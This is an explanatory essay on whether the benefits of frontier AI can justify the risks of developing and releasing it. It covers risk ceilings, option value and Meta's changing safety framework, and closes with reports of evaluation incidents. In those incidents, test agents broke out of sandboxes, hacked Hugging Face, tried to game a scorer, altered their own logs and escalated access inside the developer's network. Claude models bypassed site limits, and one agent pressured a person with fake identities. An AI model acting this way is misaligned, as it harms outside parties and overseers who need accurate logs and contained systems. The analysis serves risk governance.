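# Whether Benefits Can Justify Developing High-Risk AI Systems, and Why Development and Release Are Judged Differently

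## The question and the four kinds of answer

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta build them. The abilities that make these models valuable also make some of them dangerous. A model that helps chemists find new drugs may also help a terrorist find a new toxin, and one that writes good code can also write effective malware. The worst outcomes under discussion are catastrophes such as a biological attack with mass casualties, a cyberattack that cuts off power or water across a region, or an AI system that escapes human control. The possible benefits in medicine, science and ordinary work are also very large.

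It is hard to judge whether the benefits of a high-risk AI system can justify the danger, partly because nobody has good numbers for either. A company also makes separate decisions about training a model and releasing it. Training a dangerous model does not yet give anyone else access to it, and company rules and laws often treat training more leniently than release. Whether that leniency makes sense depends on what happens between training and release.

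### From training run to release

Development means training, fine-tuning and testing a model before anyone outside the developer can use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages. The developer first gathers and cleans data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns general patterns from that data. In post-training, developers prepare the model for use by training it on chosen examples and rewarding the outputs they want, alternating this with tests until they are satisfied with the results. They also connect the model to other software, such as a chat interface, content filters and web access. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. New capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably during development,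 so a developer may not know what a model can do until after building it.

Release means giving access to people outside the developer's organization. It can be narrow, with a few vetted partners, or broad, with millions of customers who use the model through an interface that the developer controls and can switch off. Open-weight release goes furthest: the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, so anyone can run and alter the model and no one can recall it.

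Internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, falls between development and release, but anyone who uses only those two categories will count it as development. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, separate it from development because the system is already performing tasks and producing value, though only inside the company that made it. Some rules nevertheless count it as development and others as deployment. The classification matters because a model in internal use can have fewer restrictions than the version customers get. Companies often run "helpful-only" variants, which comply with any request, and may let a model change experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI writes about 90% of the company's code.

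### Four rules for deciding

The simplest rule is to proceed when the expected benefit is larger than the expected harm. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000 lives counts as one life lost. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) quotes a version of this rule from Google's 2018 AI principles, under which the company would accept a material risk only where it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". In principle, the rule counts every benefit and harm, including the deaths of patients whom a useful model could have saved had it not been withheld. But a large enough promised benefit can outweigh any harm, and the party making the estimates often stands to gain from the release.

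A different approach is to set a ceiling on risk and weigh benefits against harms only when the risk is below it. Suppose a release has a benefit worth 60 and a 5% chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The expected harm is 50, so someone who only weighs benefits against harms would release the system. A 1% ceiling on the chance of that loss would rule out the release, even if the benefit were 600.

A conditional prohibition forbids building or releasing a model until stated safeguards exist, such as monitoring, isolation or protection against theft. Many companies' safety frameworks take this form. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes them as setting thresholds at which a company may pause deployment or further development until it has sufficient mitigations. Companies may not hold firmly to such rules. Meta changed its rule for its highest risk level from "stop development"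 to "develop with mitigations", and OpenAI paused GPT-6 Astra, a model it rated Critical, and then released it. The rule is attractive because outsiders can check whether a safeguard exists more easily than they can check an estimate of risk. But because it doesn't limit the remaining risk directly, the required safeguards may still leave more risk than anyone would knowingly have accepted.

Under an absolute prohibition, no expected benefit can override the ban. An early version appears in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), which contains an argument for destroying the more advanced machines while people still can. Present-day versions include proposals to ban superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. An absolute prohibition differs from a very low ceiling because good safeguards can bring a model under a ceiling but can't exempt it from a ban. The distinction from conditional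 prohibition is less firm, because a condition that nobody knows how to meet works as a ban until someone learns how to meet it.

### Ceilings in other hazardous industries

Regulators of older hazards have mostly settled on a ceiling on risk combined with a cost-benefit test. The approach began in Britain, where the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates industrial safety. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) sets out three tests. The first is whether the risk is so great, or the outcome so unacceptable, that the regulator must refuse it altogether. The second is whether the risk is so small that no further precaution is necessary. If it lies in between, the third is whether the operator has reduced it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The operator must keep spending on safety until further spending would be grossly disproportionate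 to the risk it removes. This standard is deliberately weighted towards safety, and the closer a plant is to the ceiling, the more its operator must spend for a given reduction in risk.

HSE set the limit of tolerable risk at a yearly chance of death of about 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public near a large plant. It adopted a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear power stations, and it treated 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. For a single accident with society-wide effects, it tentatively suggested a maximum chance of 1 in 1,000 per year, adding that society might reasonably demand a lower limit where it can choose whether to take the risk.

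Koessler and colleagues collected such figures from other fields. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the Dutch nuclear industry, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. Keeping expected deaths constant would require it to be only ten times less likely, so the Dutch rule puts extra weight on avoiding very large accidents, which are the kind of harm at issue with frontier models. The limits also vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, while the Swiss figure for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion. Regulators appear mostly to have copied their limits from other industries, and few have derived them from a systematic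 cost-benefit analysis.

The maritime industry is an exception. Its regulators worked out from aviation how much benefit to society outweighs the risk of one death, measured that benefit by company revenue, and applied the ratio to ships. This method would be awkward to use for AI because much of what people hope for from AI, such as fundamental scientific advances, may never appear in any company's revenue.

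Koessler and colleagues argue that whoever sets a risk ceiling should always take benefits into account, and that benefits should be ignored only when the ceiling is applied. Official guidance often reads as if ceilings ignore benefits altogether. On Koessler and colleagues' reading, setting a ceiling means weighing risks and benefits in advance. This protects the decision, because a company that has already built a model has strong incentives to find its risk acceptable. They also argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the ceiling, since most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

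Britain's nuclear regime is relevant to the difference between building and releasing because it controls construction as well as start-up. HSE requires a licence before construction can begin, and the licensee then needs further consents for commissioning and start-up. The licence is required even though an operator could argue that an unfuelled reactor harms nobody and that the regulator can always refuse to let it start.

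### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The limits in aviation and nuclear power are risk thresholds, which set the maximum acceptable probability of a harm of a given size. For AI, a risk threshold might cap, in percentage points, how much a model may raise the chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards or a halt once a model reaches them. One example is the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

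Capability is easier to test than risk, but it is only a proxy, because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, and how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using the two together. A company would first decide how much risk is too much. It would then work out how a model's capabilities could lead to harm, and set the capability threshold at the point where the risk would become too high without safeguards. Day-to-day decisions would rest mainly on that threshold. They add that risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them, at least for now, because there are few past incidents, rare disasters are hard to estimate in any field, and a company that must keep its estimated risk below a limit has a reason to produce a low estimate.

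Practice has only partly changed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that capability thresholds remain the usual way of deciding which risks to accept, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) objected that common phrases, such as "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon, are too vague to enforce consistently. Of the four rules, a company that has only capability thresholds has a conditional prohibition but no ceiling. Its thresholds specify when to add safeguards, but not how much residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, would be too much.

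Risk can also be measured against different baselines. Where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues prefer to measure marginal risk, the increase that the model causes. But they warn that if each company includes its competitors' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

### Why building might be judged more leniently

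Any of the four rules could apply to both building and releasing a model. The main argument for judging building less strictly is that a company can still withhold a model it has built. Before training, it can only guess how dangerous the model will be. Afterwards, it can test the model and use the results to decide whether to release or shelve it. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of being able to decide later, with better information. *Metis AI* (2026) traces the idea to Arrow and Fisher, who showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, keeping other choices open has a positive value of its own.

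A short formula captures the argument:

V = −dL + (1−d)·E[max(0, B−rL)]

V is the value of building the model, compared with never building it. With probability d, development itself ends in catastrophe, at a loss of L. Otherwise the developer has a finished model and learns r, the chance of catastrophe after release. Release is worth its benefit B minus the expected harm rL, which HSE calls "detriment". The developer releases the model if this difference is positive, and otherwise withholds it and gets zero. The "max" represents this choice, and E is the average over the possible values of r.

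For example, suppose the benefit is 10, the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe during development is 0.1%. The chance after release, r, is equally likely to be 0.2% or 5%. It averages 2.6%, so releasing a finished model without knowing r is worth 10 − 26 = −16. A developer who learns r first would release at 0.2%, which is worth 10 − 2 = 8. At 5%, release would be worth 10 − 50 = −40, so the developer would withhold the model and get zero. The average of 8 and 0 is 4, and subtracting about 1 for the risk of development makes building the model worth about 3.

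| Invented case (B = 10, L = 1,000) | Value |
|---|---|
| Never build | 0 |
| Release a finished model blind | −16 |
| Build at d = 0.1%, learn r, then choose | about +3 |
| The same at d = 0.5% | about −1 |
| d = 0.1%, but tests are right only 90% of the time | about +0.6 |
| d = 0.1%, but a 15% chance that the model gets out whatever the tests show | about 0 |

So a model whose blind release would be a bad bet can still be worth building. This argument does not depend on optimism about the model, but it compares building only with never building, and a developer can also wait. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing, which comes from scaling a technology up, from learning by waiting, which comes with time. In their model, the level of a technology can only rise, and that level can represent development as well as deployment. Restraint in development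 today therefore also has option value, because it keeps open the possibility of halting tomorrow. They propose a limit on how far the technology may advance in each period, revised as evidence arrives, rather than a complete stop. In retrospect, they judge the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments to have been premature, because people learned a great deal from continued scaling without significant harm.

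How much waiting helps depends on what people learn in the meantime. In one scenario from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), pausing for safety research when AI can automate coding cuts the probability of catastrophe by 60 percentage points, to 15%, and no later pause does better. The scenario assumes that safety research is equally productive whenever it happens and that all of it applies to later models. If stronger models make the research more productive, a later pause can work better, though it means more exposure to risk before the pause starts.

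The case for building first also has conditions. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how businesses adopt AI, repeats a caution from management research that a sequence of decisions is a true option only if the possible loss is limited, the later decision is meaningful, and the right to make it is credible. For frontier models, this means assuming that development is low-risk, testing is informative, and withholding the model is a real choice.

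In the invented example, building stops being worthwhile once the risk of development passes about 0.4%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that AI agents in internal use could sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company's control, and that this could happen even during training. Tests run just before release come too late to catch these events. If internal deployment counts as development, its risk belongs in d, and d grows for as long as internal use continues.

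Tests must be quite accurate to be useful. With the same numbers, a developer whose tests are right less than five times in six should withhold the model even after a reassuring result, and building the model is worthwhile only if the tests are right at least seven times in eight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that performance in pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world risk, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

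A withheld model can still get out through theft, a leak or its own actions, and a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars may release it because a rival is about to release one. The 15% in the table assumes that an unplanned release brings the usual benefits and risks. If theft brings all of the risk and none of the benefit, 10% is enough to cancel the case for building. The formula also gives a withheld model a value of zero, but the company may still use it on its own systems, where it produces both value and risk.

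## Meta's rule: from "stop development" to "develop with mitigations"

Meta's February 2025 rule for dangerous models required it to stop developing a model at the highest risk level if it could not make the model safe. The April 2026 version allows development to continue with mitigations. This change weakens the rule less than it appears to, because Meta also widened the set of models that count as dangerous, and the earlier requirement to stop was less final than it sounded.

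### The 2025 framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and other companies promised to identify levels of intolerable risk. Meta (2025) followed up with its Frontier AI Framework, which starts from six catastrophic outcomes, three in cybersecurity and three involving chemical or biological weapons. For each outcome, the framework describes threat scenarios, which are events that might be enough to cause that outcome. For example, one outcome is the spread of known weapons to people of low or moderate skill, and one of its scenarios is a small cell of such people succeeding at complex laboratory work. Meta would then test whether a model had the abilities that each scenario requires.

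The results would put the model at one of three levels. A Moderate model gives no significant "uplift", or added help, towards any scenario, and Meta could release it. A High model gives significant uplift but doesn't enable a whole scenario. Meta labelled this level "do not release" and would keep the model within a core research team while working to reduce the risk. A Critical model would "uniquely enable" at least one scenario, and Meta could not mitigate that risk in the planned deployment. Meta labelled this level "stop development", and only a small number of experts would keep access.

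In practice, the stop was a pause while Meta tried to bring the risk down to moderate and investigated whether any other barriers remained between the scenario and the catastrophe. If a barrier remained, Meta would add scenarios to cover it and rate the model again, which could move the model down to High. If none remained, Meta would not develop the model further until it had identified adequate mitigations. The second rating is sensible, since completing one stage of an attack is not the same as completing the whole attack, but it also let Meta change the threshold after seeing that its model had crossed it.

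Meta wrote that it would consider both risks and benefits when deciding how to develop and release models below Critical. It did not explicitly say that benefits would count for nothing at Critical, but otherwise it had little reason to limit the statement to models below that level. If so, Critical worked like the risk ceiling in nuclear regulation.

### Why few models would "uniquely enable" a disaster

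Meta defined a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome, and said a model was Critical if the scenario would not occur without that model. Suppose two companies each have a model that could guide the same group through the same attack. If either model disappeared, the group could use the other. Neither model uniquely enables the attack, so neither is Critical, even though adding a second model does not make the world safer. The first model to reach a dangerous ability might meet the test, but only until a competitor's model caught up.

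The Center for AI Policy's *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework*, a critique published the same week as the framework, raised this problem. The Center wrote that it was unclear whether a model would still count if another model or a small group of human experts could do the same thing. It also objected that a model had to have all the abilities a scenario requires, so a model that helped with a single important step would not count.

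Meta's baseline made the test even harder to meet. The framework covered only outcomes that nobody could already cause with existing tools and resources. In its uplift studies, Meta would compare people using the new model with people who had textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Each dangerous model on the market would therefore make the next one look less dangerous. Koessler and colleagues identified this problem with measuring risk against competitors' models.

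### What Meta changed in April 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the 2025 document on 7 April 2026. The main clauses compare as follows.

| Clause | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Label for Critical | "Stop development" | "Develop with mitigations" |
| Test for Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | The same test, or continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario |
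| Condition for developing a Critical model further | Meta has identified adequate mitigations | Risk is at "acceptable levels" (table) or "moderate or lower" (text) |
| Label for High | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Test for High | Significant uplift towards a scenario | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario |
| Weighing of benefits | For models below Critical | No stated limit |
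| Risks covered | Cyber, chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control |

Meta's change log says that "substantially contribute to" has replaced "uniquely enable" as the primary standard for both High and Critical. A model substantially contributes if it is "a material factor" in an outcome, which is a much easier test to meet than being the factor without which the outcome would not happen. The log's description is not quite accurate, because the 2025 test for High was significant uplift, and the 2026 test for Critical still uses "uniquely enable" for harm that comes through deployment.

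The larger change is that a model can now also be rated Critical if it could contribute to a catastrophe while Meta is still building it. Meta's examples are training and building scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. For chemical and biological risks, it also mentions theft of the model's weights, internal use and the model's own autonomy. In the formula from the previous section, these dangers belong in d, the chance that development itself ends in catastrophe, which the 2025 rule did not test.

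Meta also added loss of control as a risk domain, with scenarios in which an AI system disables the software that monitors it or behaves differently when it detects a test. The Center for AI Policy had complained that the first version covered only misuse by people. Meta changed the baseline too, so that an outcome now falls within the framework if nobody could achieve it with existing tools and "without access to general-purpose AI". An outcome that a competitor's model already makes possible is therefore no longer out of scope. But Meta did not change its definition of uplift studies, in which the comparison group still has access to existing AI models.

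So Meta made it easier for a model to count as Critical but softened the required response. Meta's public announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), called the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous" and described the wider range of risks and the new safety reports, but did not mention that Meta had dropped "stop development". The change log does record the removal. In the earlier introduction, Meta wrote that for a Critical model it could not mitigate, it would "stop development and implement the measures" in its table. In the 2026 introduction, Meta promises only to implement the measures.

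### Two conditions for continuing

Meta states the condition for developing a Critical model in two places, and the two do not match. The table of thresholds allows development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". In the text below the table, Meta says it will continue only if it has completed its risk assessments and has implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

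Meta defines "moderate or lower" risk to mean that a model could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario across plausible deployment and development scenarios, but it does not define "acceptable". The same row of the table uses "moderate or lower" for deploying a Critical model and "acceptable" only for building one. The change log supports reading "acceptable" as "moderate or lower", since it describes every level as allowing Meta to proceed once mitigations have reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

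The text and the table would treat a model that might disable its monitors during training differently. The text would require Meta to contain the model so well that it could no longer contribute materially to a catastrophe, while the table would let an executive decide that a 1-in-1,000 chance was acceptable and continue development. If the text governs, the 2026 condition is stricter than the 2025 one in one respect, because safeguards must be in place and tested, whereas before Meta only had to identify them. If the table governs, Meta has replaced the requirement to stop with a judgement about acceptable risk, and it has not published the standard for that judgement.

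### Halting development over a harm from release

The threat scenarios in Meta's 2025 rule involved people outside the company using a model to attack others. Withholding the model would prevent this, but Meta also promised to stop developing it and did not explain why that was necessary.

The definition also made the promise easy to avoid. A model was Critical only if Meta could not mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context", and Meta chose that context. A model too dangerous for anyone to download might be safe enough if only twenty vetted laboratories could use it. Almost any company would rather narrow a release plan than abandon a model, so such a rule would seldom stop development. The same phrase remains in the 2026 test for harm through deployment.

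In 2026 Meta added its reason for stopping development of a Critical model. Such a model needs very tight security, including strict limits on who can access its weights. Meta says these limits are "functionally incompatible with continued active development", which requires a broader team to work with the model.

This partly answers the objection that an unreleased model harms nobody, because a model is easier to steal or leak when more employees can access it. But the argument makes the halt depend on how the company works. If a small, cleared team could continue training in an isolated facility, or if AI agents did most of the engineering, development would no longer conflict with the access limits, and this reason for stopping would disappear. Meta also promises the access controls for Critical models only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", so commercial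 needs could loosen the limits and remove the supposed obstacle to development.

Restricting development needs no such argument when the harm arises during development itself. If training or internal use could contribute to a catastrophe, withholding the finished model doesn't prevent that harm, whereas limiting development addresses it directly. The new route is therefore a sounder basis for restricting development than anything in the 2025 version, even though Meta gave it a weaker label.

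### Whether benefits count at the top level

In the 2026 section on thresholds, Meta dropped the sentence that allowed benefits to be weighed only for models below Critical, and it did not list the change in its change log. A separate section on benefits is almost unchanged. In it, Meta says that considering both benefits and risks in decisions about developing and deploying AI can preserve the benefits while keeping risk at "an appropriate level". Meta makes no exception there for any risk level.

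Under the stricter condition in the text, development of a Critical model must still stop unless safeguards bring the risk down, however valuable the model might be. Under the looser condition in the table, benefits may now help justify development, because people usually judge whether a risk is acceptable partly by what they get in return. Meta has not said that benefits count at this level.

Below that level, the 2026 version gives benefits some specific roles. When a model crosses the threshold for cyber abilities, Meta will study how much the ability helps defenders compared with attackers, and will consider giving defenders, such as major software providers, access on different terms. Meta also sees a case for letting trusted scientists use chemical and biological abilities with fewer safeguards. In both cases, Meta would try to separate the benefit from the risk by choosing who gets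 access, so that it doesn't have to decide whether one outweighs the other.

Meta acknowledges that this decision would be hard. Risks and benefits emerge gradually and often on different timescales, so the balance between them can shift after a decision. Access to advanced models clearly helps scientific research, but the value of that research is extremely difficult to quantify, and other discoveries affect it too. Meta says that even where it could measure gains in revenue or productivity, people would still have to judge how much those gains matter to society.

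These difficulties count against using benefits to excuse a high risk. Meta has test scores and cut-offs for risk but no unit, estimate or minimum for benefits, so an outsider could not check a claim by the company that a model's benefits justified its danger.

Benefits are easier to handle in the more modest task that Meta also describes, which is choosing safeguards that control the risk without destroying the model's usefulness. Part of the loss of usefulness can be measured. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, reports how often the company's new model, Muse Spark, refused harmless requests about cybersecurity. The model refused 11.0% of them on its own and 30.3% with the extra protections of the Meta AI assistant in its fast mode.

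### The rule in use

Muse Spark was also the new framework's first test. Meta rated the model High for chemical and biological risk before adding safeguards. It scored substantially above human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and Meta could not rule out that releasing it without safeguards would substantially contribute to a threat scenario. Meta then added refusals, detection of persistent misuse and monitoring of users' long-term behaviour, judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower", and released the model in its own products. Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk were the key decision-makers on the ratings.

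Releases since then have followed the same pattern. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) describes a model that was again High for chemical and biological risk before safeguards. This time Meta also could not rule out a High rating in cybersecurity. The score on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, had risen from 65.4% to 92.9% in about three months. Meta still widened access, offering the model to outside developers with safeguards designed for that setting.

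It is unclear whether the 2025 rule would have blocked these releases. Its label for High was "do not release", and elsewhere in the document Meta said it would not release such a model externally. But the listed measure was to reduce the risk to moderate, which suggests that a model with good enough safeguards could be released. Neither Muse Spark nor version 1.1 reached Critical, so these releases tested only the High rule. They don't show how Meta would handle a model like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical under a different definition.

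The cases show how much depends on what "moderate or lower" means. As an example of its acceptance criteria, Meta cites a test on information that could help people develop biological weapons. A system should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when users apply known attack methods. A system could therefore meet this example while giving unsafe answers to up to 60% of the questions that use those methods. Muse Spark did much better on the ordinary version of the test, with the deployed system refusing 98% of the time. Meta says it may raise the thresholds for more dangerous models.

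Another example applies once a model has certain abilities, and allows harmful actions in up to 50% of cases on a test of misaligned behaviour by AI agents. Muse Spark's rate was 47.7%, while competing models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero. Version 1.1 cut the rate to 1.1%, so a far stricter limit was achievable within months. Even the stricter of Meta's two conditions for continuing development therefore relies on standards Meta sets for itself.

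In its broader objection to the 2025 framework, which applies here, the Center for AI Policy warned that profit and prestige tempt companies to rush out products, and called for binding, independent evaluations. The pressure on Meta has since grown. In October 2026, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that the company's newest models had reached the frontier, and an outside tester ranked one of them first on cybersecurity tasks (Forlini, 2026, *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*). Zuckerberg also repeated his opposition to a coordinated slowdown among AI companies.

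### Why open-weight release cannot be undone

Meta built its reputation in AI partly on open-weight models, which can't be recalled after release because people can copy the published weights and pass them on indefinitely. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that users can remove a model's safeguards by retraining it on new data at little cost, and that even well-meaning users can weaken the safeguards by accident. A licence gives limited protection. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

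In the previous section's invented example, releasing a model with a 5% chance of catastrophe had an expected value of −40. If benefits and risks accumulate evenly, and the developer discovers the danger a tenth of the way through the model's period of use, withdrawing a hosted model limits the expected value to −4. If the weights are open, the developer cannot withdraw the model, so the expected value stays at −40. Tests before release therefore need to be more reliable for an open model than for a hosted one.

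Releasing Muse Spark's weights would also remove most of its protections. Meta runs the monitoring and misuse detection on its own systems, so a downloaded copy would not include them. It would include the trained refusals, but users could strip them out. Meta left malicious retraining out of its Muse Spark tests because users had no access to the weights, so the "moderate or lower" rating does not show that an open release would be safe. For open releases, the framework requires Meta to consider attackers who retrain the model. Unless someone finds safeguards that survive retraining, a High rating for an open-weight model still amounts to "do not release", despite the new label.

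Irreversibility has advantages too. Nobody can take an open model away from the researchers and small companies that depend on it, and outsiders can inspect it without the developer's permission. Meta cites this scrutiny as a major benefit of openness. Özcan and colleagues accept that open models enable research and widen access, though they found little direct evidence of economic gains. They want openness to depend on demonstrated safety. They criticised Meta for publishing its most advanced open models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own framework. In the framework's 2026 version, Meta commits to publishing a report with each frontier release.

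That commitment did not cover Meta's next open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026. According to Meta's model card, which Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* reproduces, the model fell outside the framework's definition of frontier AI because it was generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway and rated it "moderate or lower" in all three domains, though it inferred the ratings for cyber and loss of control from Muse Spark's. It also reasoned that Muse Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats because larger open-weight models were already more capable. Withholding a weaker model protects few people when anyone can download a stronger one, but if another developer should never have released one of those larger models, the mistake lowers the standard for every later release.

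## The Hugging Face breach and other harm done before release

Meta's 2026 rule covers models that could contribute to a catastrophe while the company is still building them. In July 2026, three months after Meta published the rule, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The breach was not a catastrophe, but it is relevant to whether building a model is safe as long as nobody outside the company can use it, because OpenAI had never intended to release the model that did most of the damage.

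### How the test went wrong

OpenAI wanted to measure how well several of its models could hack, to decide what safeguards they would need on release. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require an AI agent (a model that uses software tools on its own) to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to an internal research model and, to a lesser extent, to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is about the same size.

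Testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had therefore reduced the models' refusals and left off the classifiers that block dangerous activity in its products. It also ran the test without its chain-of-thought monitors, which scan a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The main remaining protection was the sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct access to the internet.

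The sandbox had already failed during training. In May, agents began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service, which they also used to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both problems late that month. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about the message board, but Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and OpenAI resumed testing. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

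The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, using login credentials exposed online and previously unknown software flaws. They ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained passwords and some internal data. Other outsiders affected included a customer of the cloud company Modal and the owners of four accounts on other services.

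Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and shut the agents out after two days, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew who was responsible. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

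Meanwhile the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. An alert on 19 July finally prompted an investigation. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and publicly took responsibility the next day.

OpenAI first thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the test answers. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's request and found that the agents could already produce the answers by cheating. They wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could make the answers look legitimate, and they put a lot of effort into altering the logs of their own actions. About 700 agents joined the attack, but they gained nothing because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check they were trying to defeat. A security team that had asked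 what an attacker could gain from Hugging Face would probably not have predicted this attack.

### The cases at Meta and Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Axios, in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), reported that models including Mythos 5 and an internal research model had gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations during pre-deployment tests. Anthropic and an outside testing partner had misunderstood each other, and the test environment was connected to the internet.

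Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. According to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), the testing firm Irregular had misconfigured an environment, and a Meta model went online and exploited a flaw in another company's service. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) cites a report in The Information identifying the model as Muse Spark 1.1, for which Meta had been unable to rule out a High cybersecurity rating. Meta released that model in July, and Axios reports that the hack happened during testing before deployment.

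In these cases someone had left the internet connection open, so the models did not have to break out. Irregular acknowledged its part, and CyberScoop reported that the affected tests involved models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Irregular also linked Meta's case to the problem Anthropic had disclosed. Three competing developers were therefore exposed to mistakes at the same contractor, so their risks are not independent.

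Government tests have gone wrong too. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access in its cyber tests, found that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had targeted real people and organisations. One agent created fake online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. Outside testing is a common remedy for developers' conflicts of interest, but it also means more organisations must contain dangerous models.

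All of these cases arose in evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, also covers work that its Claude models did for its own staff. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier hacking.

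Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This works for tests that can run offline, but it is poorly suited to internal use, because an agent that does research or office work often needs to reach real websites.

### A cost that the developer does not bear alone

The Hugging Face breach makes it hard to argue that d, the risk of development in the opening section's formula, is zero, though it doesn't measure d. A model got out of its test environment and into another organisation's systems, and its developer failed to notice for more than a week. A catastrophe could begin the same way. The formula leaves out smaller harms, such as stolen code and the cost of cleaning up after an intrusion, which would lower the value of building a model even without a catastrophe.

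The formula also leaves out any harm done in learning r, the chance of catastrophe after release. At OpenAI, the test meant to show how dangerous the models were caused the damage. OpenAI had given some agents far more computing effort per task than its customers can buy, and the agents that used the most were the main cause of the incident. A more demanding test can reveal more about a model, but it can also be more dangerous to run. If the developer has to take serious risks to get the information, the option value of building first is smaller than it looks.

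Much of the harm falls on people outside the company. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) stressed that the models had attacked third parties who neither knew about the evaluations nor had any role in them. Who bears the harm affects which models a company will choose to build. In the earlier invented example, a 0.5% chance of catastrophe during development made building worth about −1 to everyone combined. Suppose outsiders would bear four-fifths of the expected development loss of 5. A developer that ignored their share would count a loss of only 1 and value the same project at about +3.

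OpenAI did face some of the consequences. It paused some of its training, and Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena. But this happened because investigators traced the attack to OpenAI. A developer has less reason to be careful if it expects nobody to trace the damage back to it.

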